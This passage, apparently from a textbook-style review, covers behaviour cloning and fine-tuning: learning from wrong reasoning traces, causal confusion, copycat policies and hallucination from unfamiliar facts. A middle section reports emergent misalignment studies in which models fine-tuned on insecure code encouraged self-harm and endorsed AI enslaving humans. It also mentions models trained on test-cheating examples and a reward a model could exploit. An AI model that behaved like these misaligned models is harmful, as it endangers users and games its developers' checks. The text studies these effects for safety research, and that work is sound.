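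Most of the demonstrations came from an earlier version of R1 and were filtered by success. For each reasoning problem, the version that had completed the first round of reinforcement learning wrote several answers, and the developers kept only correct ones. They checked some with fixed rules and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare others with a reference answer. They also removed answers whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

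For the roughly 200,000 other examples, the developers reused some of DeepSeek-V3's training data and added software tasks. For some prompts, they had DeepSeek-V3 write out its reasoning before the answer, but not for simple greetings. People checked the results. Nearly all the examples had only one exchange, which *DeepSeek-R1* mentions as a possible weakness in longer conversations. LIMA's 30 dialogues suggest that adding a few dialogues might help.

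The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues still presents fine-tuning before reinforcement learning as the standard order. Jiang and colleagues surveyed work from 2023 to 2025 and found that researchers increasingly combined the two methods. The source of the demonstrations has changed more. In the same survey, researchers moved from buying answers from commercial models to generating them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

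Verma writes that "supervised fine-tuning teaches form", while later stages teach taste and judgment. This describes LIMA and R1's first few thousand examples well, but it is too narrow for the small models trained on reasoning traces, which became much better at mathematics through cloning alone.

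## What language models learn from wrong answers

When DeepSeek fine-tuned R1, it kept only reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. But Guha and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested for removing bad answers made a significant difference, which suggests that a clone may learn something useful from incorrect data.

Language models cloned from wrong answers turn out very differently depending on what is wrong, even though the log loss treats all errors alike. A worked solution may reach the wrong answer after one slip, consist mostly of invalid steps, or contain valid steps in an order that makes no sense. An answer may also state a false fact without any working, or give harmful advice.

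*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer caused by a single slip. The problem is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004, which cancels to 502. A model rewrote each fraction as (k + 1)/k and cancelled the common factors, but it started counting at k = 2 instead of k = 1 and answered 503/2. A program that checks final answers rejects this trace, although most of it shows how to solve the problem. Such a program can also accept faulty reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which a model confused the cases in a counting problem but reached the right total, 9, by luck.

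### Changing the content or the order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct maths traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and made several versions of the set, each with one feature altered. They also collected about the same number of traces that ended in a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, on each set. The table shows average scores on four maths tests.

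| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct traces without phrases such as "wait" | 63.0% |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct traces with all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct traces with all steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

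Training on wrong answers lowered the clone's score by only 3.2 points, and most of that gap comes from three problems in one 30-problem test. Shuffling the steps eliminated the benefit of fine-tuning and lowered the score on every test. The clone trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

When 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears in its place 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A clone that favours the most likely token can therefore still write the right digit. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the clone can't learn which is right. The experiment with random digits shows that a clone can tolerate scattered errors, but it doesn't show that the numbers don't matter.

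### Weak teachers and stronger students

Language model researchers often call the demonstrator the teacher and the clone the student. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used teachers that were smaller than their students but had learned through reinforcement learning to reason step by step. They had each teacher write one solution to each training problem, then fine-tuned students on the wrong solutions, the correct ones or all of them. The table gives average scores on four maths tests and one science test.

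| Student and teacher (parameters) | Teacher | Student before training | Wrong only | Correct only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, taught by 1.5 billion | 30.9% | 30.7% | 43.8% | 50.8% | 45.6% |
| 14 billion, taught by 7 billion | 50.5% | 35.9% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| 32 billion, taught by 14 billion | 54.7% | 38.9% | 55.9% | 59.8% | 58.7% |

(For the 14-billion student trained on correct solutions, the text of the paper gives 53.5%, but the five test scores average 53.2%.)

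The smallest student beat its teacher by 13 points after training only on solutions with wrong final answers. Correct solutions worked better for all three students, but the comparison may be unfair because the two sets may differ in size. The 14-billion-parameter teacher solves 81% of problems in a similar test, so it probably produced far fewer wrong solutions than correct ones. Yuan and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two sets.

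The gains over the untrained students may also overstate how much reasoning improved. Before training, the smallest student scored 14.1% on the four-option science test, where guessing would score 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. That test accounts for a third of the student's average gain from training on wrong solutions.

A teacher can also be too weak. When the same student learned from all the solutions of a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters, its score on one maths test fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. When it learned from only that teacher's correct solutions, its score rose to 69.2% instead.

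### Comparisons with similar amounts of data

The October 2026 study by Yu and colleagues controls the amount of data better. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They fine-tuned four models on each set, using both the log loss and an alternative. On average, models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the maths accuracy of models trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much.

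With the log loss, training on correct traces raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 19.1% to 42.8%, and training on wrong traces raised it to 43.2%. Llama 3.1 had the largest gap, scoring 29.2% after training on correct traces and 26.7% after training on wrong ones. Averaged over three tests of science, programming and general knowledge, the scores of the two versions of each model differed by at most 1.6 points, and two of the four models scored higher after training on wrong traces.

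The result also held when the training problems came from science. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.6% on non-maths tests after learning from correct traces and 38.5% after learning from wrong ones.

The sets still differ in more than correctness. The wrong set is 16% larger, and it contains more attempts at hard problems because models fail those more often. Either difference could make the errors look less harmful than they are.

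Yu and colleagues also retested the models on the training problems. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on wrong traces solved 34.6% of them, compared with 13.1% before training and 36.4% for the version trained on correct traces. A model that had memorised the wrong traces would have repeated their wrong answers.

Wrong traces can even be better training data than correct solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on human solutions and on traces from a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family. The table shows the best score each version reached during training. Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, has no human solutions.

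| Task | Human solutions | Wrong model traces | Correct model traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

On GSM8K, the larger model made so few mistakes that the researchers had only 594 wrong traces, so they cut the other two sets to the same size. On Countdown, they used 7,131 traces of each kind, and correct traces worked about twice as well as wrong ones. One reason may be that a Countdown solution is only a few operations long and has to hit the target exactly, so a failed attempt contains less worth copying.

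### When wrong traces do damage

Chandra and colleagues also had the 27-billion-parameter model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct traces. As the flawed share of the training data rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Without fine-tuning or examples it had scored 12%, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse.

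*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025) gives the clearest evidence against training on incorrect data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a stronger model's reasoning about reading-comprehension questions, then tested it on questions about people of different ages, religions and nationalities. The passage answers only some of these questions. For the rest, the model should say that the answer isn't given rather than rely on a stereotype.

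| Training traces | Age | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.8% | 49.5% | 42.1% |
| Correct only | 75.6% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| All | 63.7% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| Incorrect only | 15.9% | 13.4% | 14.4% |

The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the collapse on its own, because a random fifth of the correct traces worked nearly as well as all of them. Mistakes in reading comprehension may follow a pattern that the clone learned, such as answering when the passage gives no answer. A clone with only that habit would still do well when the passage contains the answer, but this one scored about 16% on both kinds of question, so the training may also have damaged the form of its answers. An exact-match check labelled the traces, so the incorrect set may include sensible answers in unexpected wording.

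A language model gains least from a wrong factual answer that shows no working, because it can copy only the error and the style. In the GPT-2 test by Abreu and colleagues, the clone sampled at temperature 1 was wrong about as often as its sources.

### Why wrong traces can help

Part of the explanation is that most steps in a wrong trace are right. Yu and colleagues' traces average 1,337 tokens, so a five-token final answer makes up less than 0.4% of the terms in the log loss. When Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers from the 27-billion-parameter model, six had only minor problems, while four of ten traces with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. The steady decline with thoroughly flawed solutions also fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, so their result mainly concerns isolated mistakes.

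The form of the reasoning also seems to transfer, including habits like breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results. Yuan and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained to reason produced a better student than a 32-billion-parameter teacher without that training, even though the larger teacher was more accurate. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two models only on problems the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as they did with 3,000 random problems, so they can't have gained much from new answers.

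Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on brief worked answers from a standard maths collection lowered their model's average score from 56.7% to about 44%, whereas fine-tuning on long traces with wrong answers raised it to 63.1%. The model was already fairly good at maths, and no longer writing out long solutions harmed it more than copying mistakes did.

Chandra and colleagues favour another explanation, that a clone learns more easily from a similar model's text because that text resembles what the clone would write anyway. They had the 27-billion model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. This raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion version's from 30% to 37%. Similarity may help, but it isn't enough. The thoroughly flawed solutions were as easy for the clone to predict at the start of training as the correct traces were, and training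 on them still made the clone worse.

Finally, filtering by answer tends to remove hard problems. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) shortened a reasoning model's working by fine-tuning it on 1,000 traces. The model scored 50.0% on one competition and 53.3% on another. When trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Filtering had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. However, the full set was more than twice as large, and each competition has only 30 problems. Yu and colleagues' success with easy problems also suggests that hard ones aren't essential.

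Adding wrong traces is most useful when correct ones are scarce. With only 512 correct traces, Yu and colleagues raised a small model's maths score from 20.4% to 26.4% by adding five times as many wrong ones. The benefit was smaller when they started with more correct traces. They didn't test whether the same number of additional correct traces would have worked better.

### When bad answers change a model's conduct

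All these experiments measured accuracy. Training on certain bad answers changes how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, which an accuracy test would miss. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. When asked about other things, the models sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves, said that AI should enslave humans, or made sexist remarks. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was especially strong in GPT-4o, and experts surveyed before publication had not expected it.

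One of the researchers described two controls in a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on the same insecure code caused little or none when the prompts asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The misaligned models still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards.

Later work made the effect easier to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it in three families of models, including a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The paper also showed that a tiny change to a network, adding the product of two vectors to a single weight matrix, can cause it. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports that training on bad medical advice also causes misalignment on questions unrelated to medicine.

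It is less clear how common the behaviour is. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the cleanest tests on an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, found misaligned answers only 4% to 6% of the time, and argued that the larger headline figures depended on how the researchers chose the test questions. Even a 5% rate would be serious for a widely used assistant, though most of its answers would still be normal.

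### Slips and sabotage

The best current explanation is that training on harmful answers makes the model imitate the kind of writer who would give them, much as LIMA's examples seem to have made it imitate careful ones. A simplified calculation with two characters, a careful assistant and a saboteur, shows how this could work. Bayes' rule gives

odds of saboteur after training = odds before × Πᵢ P(answer i | saboteur) / P(answer i | careful assistant).

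Suppose the odds in favour of the saboteur start at 1 to 1,000. The saboteur hides a security hole in 90% of programs, and the careful assistant leaves one in 1%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds by 90, so after three of them the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the saboteur. If the user asked for insecure code to use in a lesson, both characters would write it and the odds would hardly change, which matches the results of the controls.

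Real fine-tuning is much less decisive, as the rate of 4% to 6% shows. *Emergent Misalignment as Contextual Role Inference* argues that the effect should be partial if several roles compete and small cues in the context determine which one prevails.

Studies of models' internal activity support the general idea. Soligo (2025) cites work at OpenAI which found that misalignment corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and work at Anthropic which found that pushing a model along such directions during fine-tuning affects which traits it learns. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could use a model's internal activity on a test question before the harmful training to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already had.

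The explanation also suggests a remedy, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* calls inoculation prompting. Researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on software tests in which the prompts asked for cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. In a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, Qureshi adds that good behaviour learned through narrow training might spread in the same way.

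On this account, a wrong answer is dangerous to train on when it is much more likely to come from someone careless of the reader's interests than from someone trying to help. Honest solvers often get hard maths problems wrong. The model that supplied the traces for Yu and colleagues was wrong 54% of the time, and a saboteur would be unlikely to write a careful solution with one miscount. But a competent, well-meaning expert would rarely write code with hidden security holes or give dangerous medical advice. This distinction is an inference, since the maths experiments didn't test the clones for misalignment.

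The calculation above suggests that training data could pass a safety screen that checks one example at a time and still make a model misaligned. An answer that the saboteur is only 5% more likely to give looks harmless, but 200 such answers multiply the odds that the source is the saboteur by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Developers therefore need to test how the trained model behaves as well as screen its data. Checking final answers is no substitute, because it would reject the miscounted product and could accept a program that works but has a security hole.

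## When the clone and the demonstrator have different information

Even a faultless demonstration can teach a clone the wrong behaviour if the clone and the demonstrator have different information. The clone may see a cue that the demonstrator ignored, lack a fact that the demonstrator relied on, or have learned something from other data that the demonstrator didn't know. In each case, training with log loss favours accurate predictions of the demonstrator's action, whatever the clone bases them on.

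### A misleading cue

De Haan and colleagues explain causal confusion with the example of a car whose camera also captures the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next, so the light predicts braking very well. A clone can reach a low loss by braking when the light is on. But when this clone drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A clone trained with the dashboard covered has to respond to the pedestrian and drives better, even though it has less information.

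Testing the clone on recordings kept out of training doesn't reveal the problem. The expert drove in those recordings too, so the light is as good a predictor there as in the training data. It stops being useful only when the clone is driving.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that one network's screen also included a small symbol showing the previous action. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

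They also cite Wang and colleagues' results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. When a clone received the car's past positions as well as the current view, its prediction error on recorded driving fell from 0.989 to 0.834. But its average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, and the number of times someone had to intervene rose from 1.30 to 2.94. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so that difference is uncertain on its own, but the rise in interventions also suggests that the clone drove worse.

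### Copying the previous action

The most common false cue is probably the demonstrator's own last action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call reliance on this cue the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a car waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only one frame of a 600-frame recording, when the driver switches from the brake to the accelerator. If that policy controlled the car, the car would never set off.

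A clone can learn this habit even without being given past actions, because it can work out the last action from how the car moved between two consecutive camera frames. This may be why several research groups found that clones drove better from a single frame than from a series.

Wen and colleagues looked for the habit in clones that controlled six simulated robots and saw the last two observations. For the experts and the clones separately, they trained a network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. The error in predicting the clone's actions was less than 3% of the error for the expert's in a task with a humanoid figure, and about 30% in one with a two-legged running figure.

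Averaging over an expert's random variations also makes a clone more predictable, which could explain part of this gap without any copying. But some of the failures look like copying. One walking figure fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and some of the running figures never started to move. Clones whose actions were especially predictable compared with the expert's also tended to earn less reward.

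The problem persists. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) cites evidence that a simple network using the car's own state can outperform elaborate driving systems on existing tests. In ordinary driving data, a car's recent movement largely determines where it goes next, so a system can score well on these tests by extrapolating that movement. The researchers therefore built a test that gives the car several destinations from the same starting situation, for example by requiring a left turn where the recorded driver went straight on.

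### Removing a false cue

Engineers can hide the cue, but they may lose useful information with it. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car in front is moving, for example. As a compromise, they can hide the car's past positions in some training examples, so that the clone can't depend on them. When de Haan and colleagues tried a similar method, it helped in two simple control tasks but in only one of three Atari games.

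Their own method finds the right cues by trial and error. They describe each situation as a list of separate features and train one network to act with any subset of them. They then let the network play with different subsets, record the scores, and estimate one weight per feature for how much it helps or harms. This avoids testing every subset, of which there are about a billion for an image described by 30 features. In Pong, the method brought the clone back to the level of a similar clone that had never seen the false cue.

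The method needs someone to score the clone's performance, and it needs features that separate the true cause from the false cue. Both requirements are hard to meet on a real road. In a variant, an expert labels selected situations instead of scoring performance. This variant needed far fewer labels than DAgger in two control tasks but didn't work in the Atari games.

Wen and colleagues' method requires only the recordings. They divide the clone into an encoder, which summarises what it has seen, and a second part that chooses the action from the summary. They train another network to recover the expert's previous action from the summary, and train the encoder to prevent this. The previous action often does help to predict the next one, so removing all information about it would discard too much. They therefore also give that other network the correct next action. Hiding information that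 the two actions share then has no benefit, so the encoder removes only information specific to the previous action. They report that this significantly improved performance.

### Whether scale solves the problem

A larger model trained on more data may learn to ignore false cues without any special method. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested this with Pixels2Play, a family of clones that play 3D video games. They collected more than 8,300 hours of human play and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models receive their own past actions as input, so they may learn to copy those actions. Yue and colleagues kept this input because it made the play look more human, with keys held down for several frames at a time.

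They first built a toy version of the brake-light problem. The input states whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on, along with three random values. To measure which cue a network uses, they compare two cases:

log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on).

A higher value means the network relies more on the obstacle. Networks with more layers learned to rely on it faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could have represented the right rule.

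Nobody knows the true causes of every action in a commercial game, so the researchers used a substitute measure for the full models. They replaced about half of the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions of a model that only copies past actions would barely change. The change grew with model size and the amount of training data, except when the training set was very small.

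The measure shows that larger models rely more on the screen, but not that they rely on the right parts of it. The misleading brake light in the original example is visible too. The improvement in play was also modest. The average lap time in a simple hovercraft game fell from 41.1 seconds for the smallest model to 36.8 for the largest, with a spread of several seconds for most models.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a shortcut that more data can't remove. The robots in the study combine a large pretrained model with a small correction module. The large model proposes an action b, and a human operator sometimes takes over with a different action h. The module learns to predict the difference, h − b, and the robot carries out the sum of the proposal and the predicted correction.

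If the module receives the proposal that it has to correct as input, it can learn to cancel the proposal out. Suppose the large model proposes moving the gripper 10 mm to the right, and the operator moves it 7 mm. The module should output −3. But if it receives the 10 as input, it can output −10 plus its own estimate of the operator's movement. Adding that output to the proposal leaves only the estimate, so the module is cloning the operator from scratch.

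Guo and colleagues prove that, for any amount of data, a module f(b, …) minimises the error in correcting the large model's proposed action b if and only if b + f(b, …) minimises the error in copying the operator. In a simulated task in which a robot had to place a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a module that received the size of the proposed action but not the action itself raised this to 95.0%, while adding one that received the whole action lowered it to 40.0%. These figures come from few trials, and the module that received the whole action still improved on the large model in how well the pad covered its target.

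The proof doesn't show that the shortcut must do harm. With enough corrections and a capable enough module, cloning the operator from scratch could work too. The shortcut does harm here because the module is small and has few examples, so it replaces a good model with a poor one. Guo and colleagues distinguish their case from that of the brake light, which happens to predict the right action but isn't part of the formula for it.

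Their result is therefore compatible with that of Yue and colleagues. In the toy problem, the obstacle predicts braking in every frame, whereas the light is wrong whenever the driver starts or stops braking. Relying on the obstacle gives a lower log loss, and more training helps the network learn to do so. But if fog hid the obstacle from the camera, the light would be the best predictor available, and a perfect clone would rely on it however much data it had.

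### When the clone knows less

Suppose an employee of a delivery company answers customers' questions with the tracking system open on her screen. She correctly writes "Your parcel is in Leeds". A language model is trained on her answers but has no access to the tracking system. If a fifth of the parcels were in Leeds, the model with the lowest log loss outputs "Leeds" a fifth of the time and names other towns as often as they appear in her answers. It never outputs "I can't see where your parcel is", because the employee never needed to write that.

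Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gives the general argument. Let h be the hidden information and x the demonstrator's answer. The clone learns

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing h and then answering as if the guess were a known fact. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, so that it gives Leeds 20% and Leeds is the right answer 20% of the time, the customer sees only a confident sentence without the probability.

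The same applies to asking questions and using tools. A clone asks for information as often as the demonstrator did, even if it needs to ask more often. If it is worse at mental arithmetic than the demonstrator, it uses a calculator too rarely. Gao considers this dangerous because nothing signals the failure. Developers could try to give the model everything the demonstrator knew, but if they forgot something, the model would guess what was missing.

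John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. According to a report by The Decoder, his example was a question about the name of the film about Han Solo. If the model learned the name in pretraining, the example answer "Solo" teaches it to state facts it has learned, but otherwise the same correct answer teaches it to state facts it hasn't learned. The people who write the answers usually can't tell which of these they are teaching. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the answers, so Schulman expected small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers to make up more facts.

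### Treating a guess as evidence

Once a model has made a guess, the guess becomes part of its input. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this can make an uncertain model falsely certain. In their example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert had been told.

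When the model has to choose, it picks each box with probability ½, as it should. Suppose it picks box 1. In all the records, the prize was in box 1 whenever the expert opened box 1, so the model now predicts a prize with probability 1. The true probability is still ½, because the model chose at random.

The mistake is to treat an action by the model as if the expert had taken it. If θ is the position of the prize and a is the chosen box, the model computes

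P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ),

where the last factor is the evidence that an informed choice would provide. A random choice provides none. The right calculation treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), and leaves that factor out:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

The model should still learn from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues therefore conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. If the model can see where the prize is, both calculations give the same result, so the problem disappears. Otherwise, the right calculation requires knowing what causes what, which can't be determined from the recorded sequences alone.

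In the delivery example, a model that has written "Leeds" may go on to say that the parcel will arrive from the Leeds depot tomorrow. The rest of its answer is consistent with the guess, as it would be if the employee had looked the parcel up. The same kind of inference from earlier output was useful in the example of the ten demonstrators, where a clone that saw its own earlier actions behaved consistently like a careful person. The hidden fact there was whom to imitate, which the clone could settle by choosing, but a model can't settle where a parcel is by choosing a location.

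### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Two studies from 2024 tested these arguments on language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose that when a model can't work out the answers to some training questions, it learns what answers to such questions usually look like, and then gives answers of that kind to new questions that are unfamiliar.

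In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one copy's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other's, they were always B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards choosing all four letters equally often, and the second towards choosing only B or C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how the models guessed.

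In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured a different effect, the loss of facts that a model already knew. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

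The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all of them and was less accurate on other questions. When every training fact was unknown, test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts the original model had known well, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

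The damage also spread to types of question that weren't in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. The models learned both kinds perfectly, so both should have done similar damage if the harm came from learning to answer without knowing.

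After a model was trained on facts about a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on known facts had fallen by 39 points from its peak. When the places had random codes for names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many places there were. Names that mixed real parts and code caused a drop between these two. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old facts about similar names. In their example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can lead a model to place Milan there too.

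This is good evidence about why models lose facts, but it doesn't refute Gao or Schulman. The model could answer all the test questions before, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily it makes up answers to questions it never could answer. Kang and colleagues' results address that more directly. A model may also learn to make up answers only for names that look like codes, which a test on real places would miss.

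### Matching the answers to what the model knows

The arguments of Gao and Schulman suggest replacing answers that the model doesn't know with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The table converts their results into shares of all test questions.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
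|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but the model also gave fewer right ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It would usually be worthwhile for medical advice, but not in a quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses.

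The replacements have to match the gaps in the model's knowledge. When Kang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar training questions, the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model gave it equally often for familiar and unfamiliar test questions. Adding modest-sounding examples to a dataset therefore isn't enough. Because models differ in what they know, a set of answers that suits one model may not suit another.

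Long answers are harder, because a biography may mix facts that are familiar to the model with facts that aren't. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. A reward model scored the claims, but its scores were also less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. When trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, it tended to score unfamiliar claims too highly. Training it on answers written by the same base model prevented this, because that model's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false and had low scores. With this second reward model, 64% of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 47% after fine-tuning alone. In plot summaries, the share rose from 45% to 80%.

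Other remedies protect existing knowledge. Developers can leave unknown facts out of the fine-tuning data, an approach that Gekhman and colleagues say influenced the training of Meta's Llama 3. If the model has to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues suggest keeping a copy from early in fine-tuning and penalising later versions for making different predictions. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty. Neither method teaches a model to admit ignorance, so training on "I don't know" answers is still useful.

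### When the clone knows more

A pretrained model's training data may include many correct accounts of a subject that the person writing its example answers misunderstood. The log loss then trains the model to give that person's answer instead of the better one. Gao predicts that such a clone may even collect information it could use and then decide as badly as the human would. The Decoder reports a similar warning from Schulman that training on wrong answers can teach a model to withhold information it has.

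A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model has lost the relevant knowledge or still has it but doesn't express it. To find out, researchers can look for the knowledge in the model's internal activity, sample many answers, or briefly retrain the model on examples that don't contain that knowledge. If the knowledge returns after retraining, the model had not lost it.

The clearest evidence comes from the chess study by Jiao and colleagues. With Maia-2 set to a beginner's rating, retraining only its final layer was enough for it to find most of the best moves. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players' games, and a network trained only on beginners' games might never have acquired that ability.

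Gekhman and colleagues provide some evidence from language models. They tested a model on facts that it had originally got right with some prompts and wrong with others. It answered 60.1% of these questions correctly after fine-tuning on facts it had consistently got right, and 69.9% after fine-tuning on facts it had got right only some of the time. The test facts weren't in either training set, so the higher score must come from knowledge that was already in the model. Both versions answered over 98% of the easiest questions correctly, so general damage to the first version is an unlikely explanation for its lower score.

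A language model may still hold facts it seems to have forgotten. In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical model, a language model gets Milan wrong when the score for Greece overtakes the score for Italy, which can happen without erasing the link to Italy. They also cite studies in which models failed to state facts they held internally, and others in which step-by-step reasoning sometimes recovered such facts.

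None of these language experiments had a model imitate people who knew less than it did. They therefore show that fine-tuning can leave knowledge unused, but not how often imitation causes this. Murphy and Saenz's medical model comes closer to showing withheld ability in practice, because it usually handled emergencies badly but could handle them well. Someone who read only one answer per patient would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

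## Imitation compared with training by reward

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because it scores a model's actions by their results rather than by how well they match someone else's. Developers still rely heavily on imitation, partly because it is easier and many people consider it safer.

### Practical advantages

Imitation avoids the need to write a reward, which is tricky even for small tasks. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used a card game in which a model must combine four numbers to make 24. They gave 5 points for a correct formula, 1 point for a formula that used the right numbers but missed the target, minus 2 for wrong numbers and minus 3 for illegal syntax. A model could therefore earn a point per game without ever solving one. Avoiding a written reward matters less where a computer can check the answer, as in much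 of mathematics, and more for tasks such as giving tactful advice. Imitation still requires someone to judge whose behaviour to record.

Imitation also needs no exploration, so it works on tasks that the untrained model never completes. In GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and answer i with reward rᵢ gets the weight

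Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

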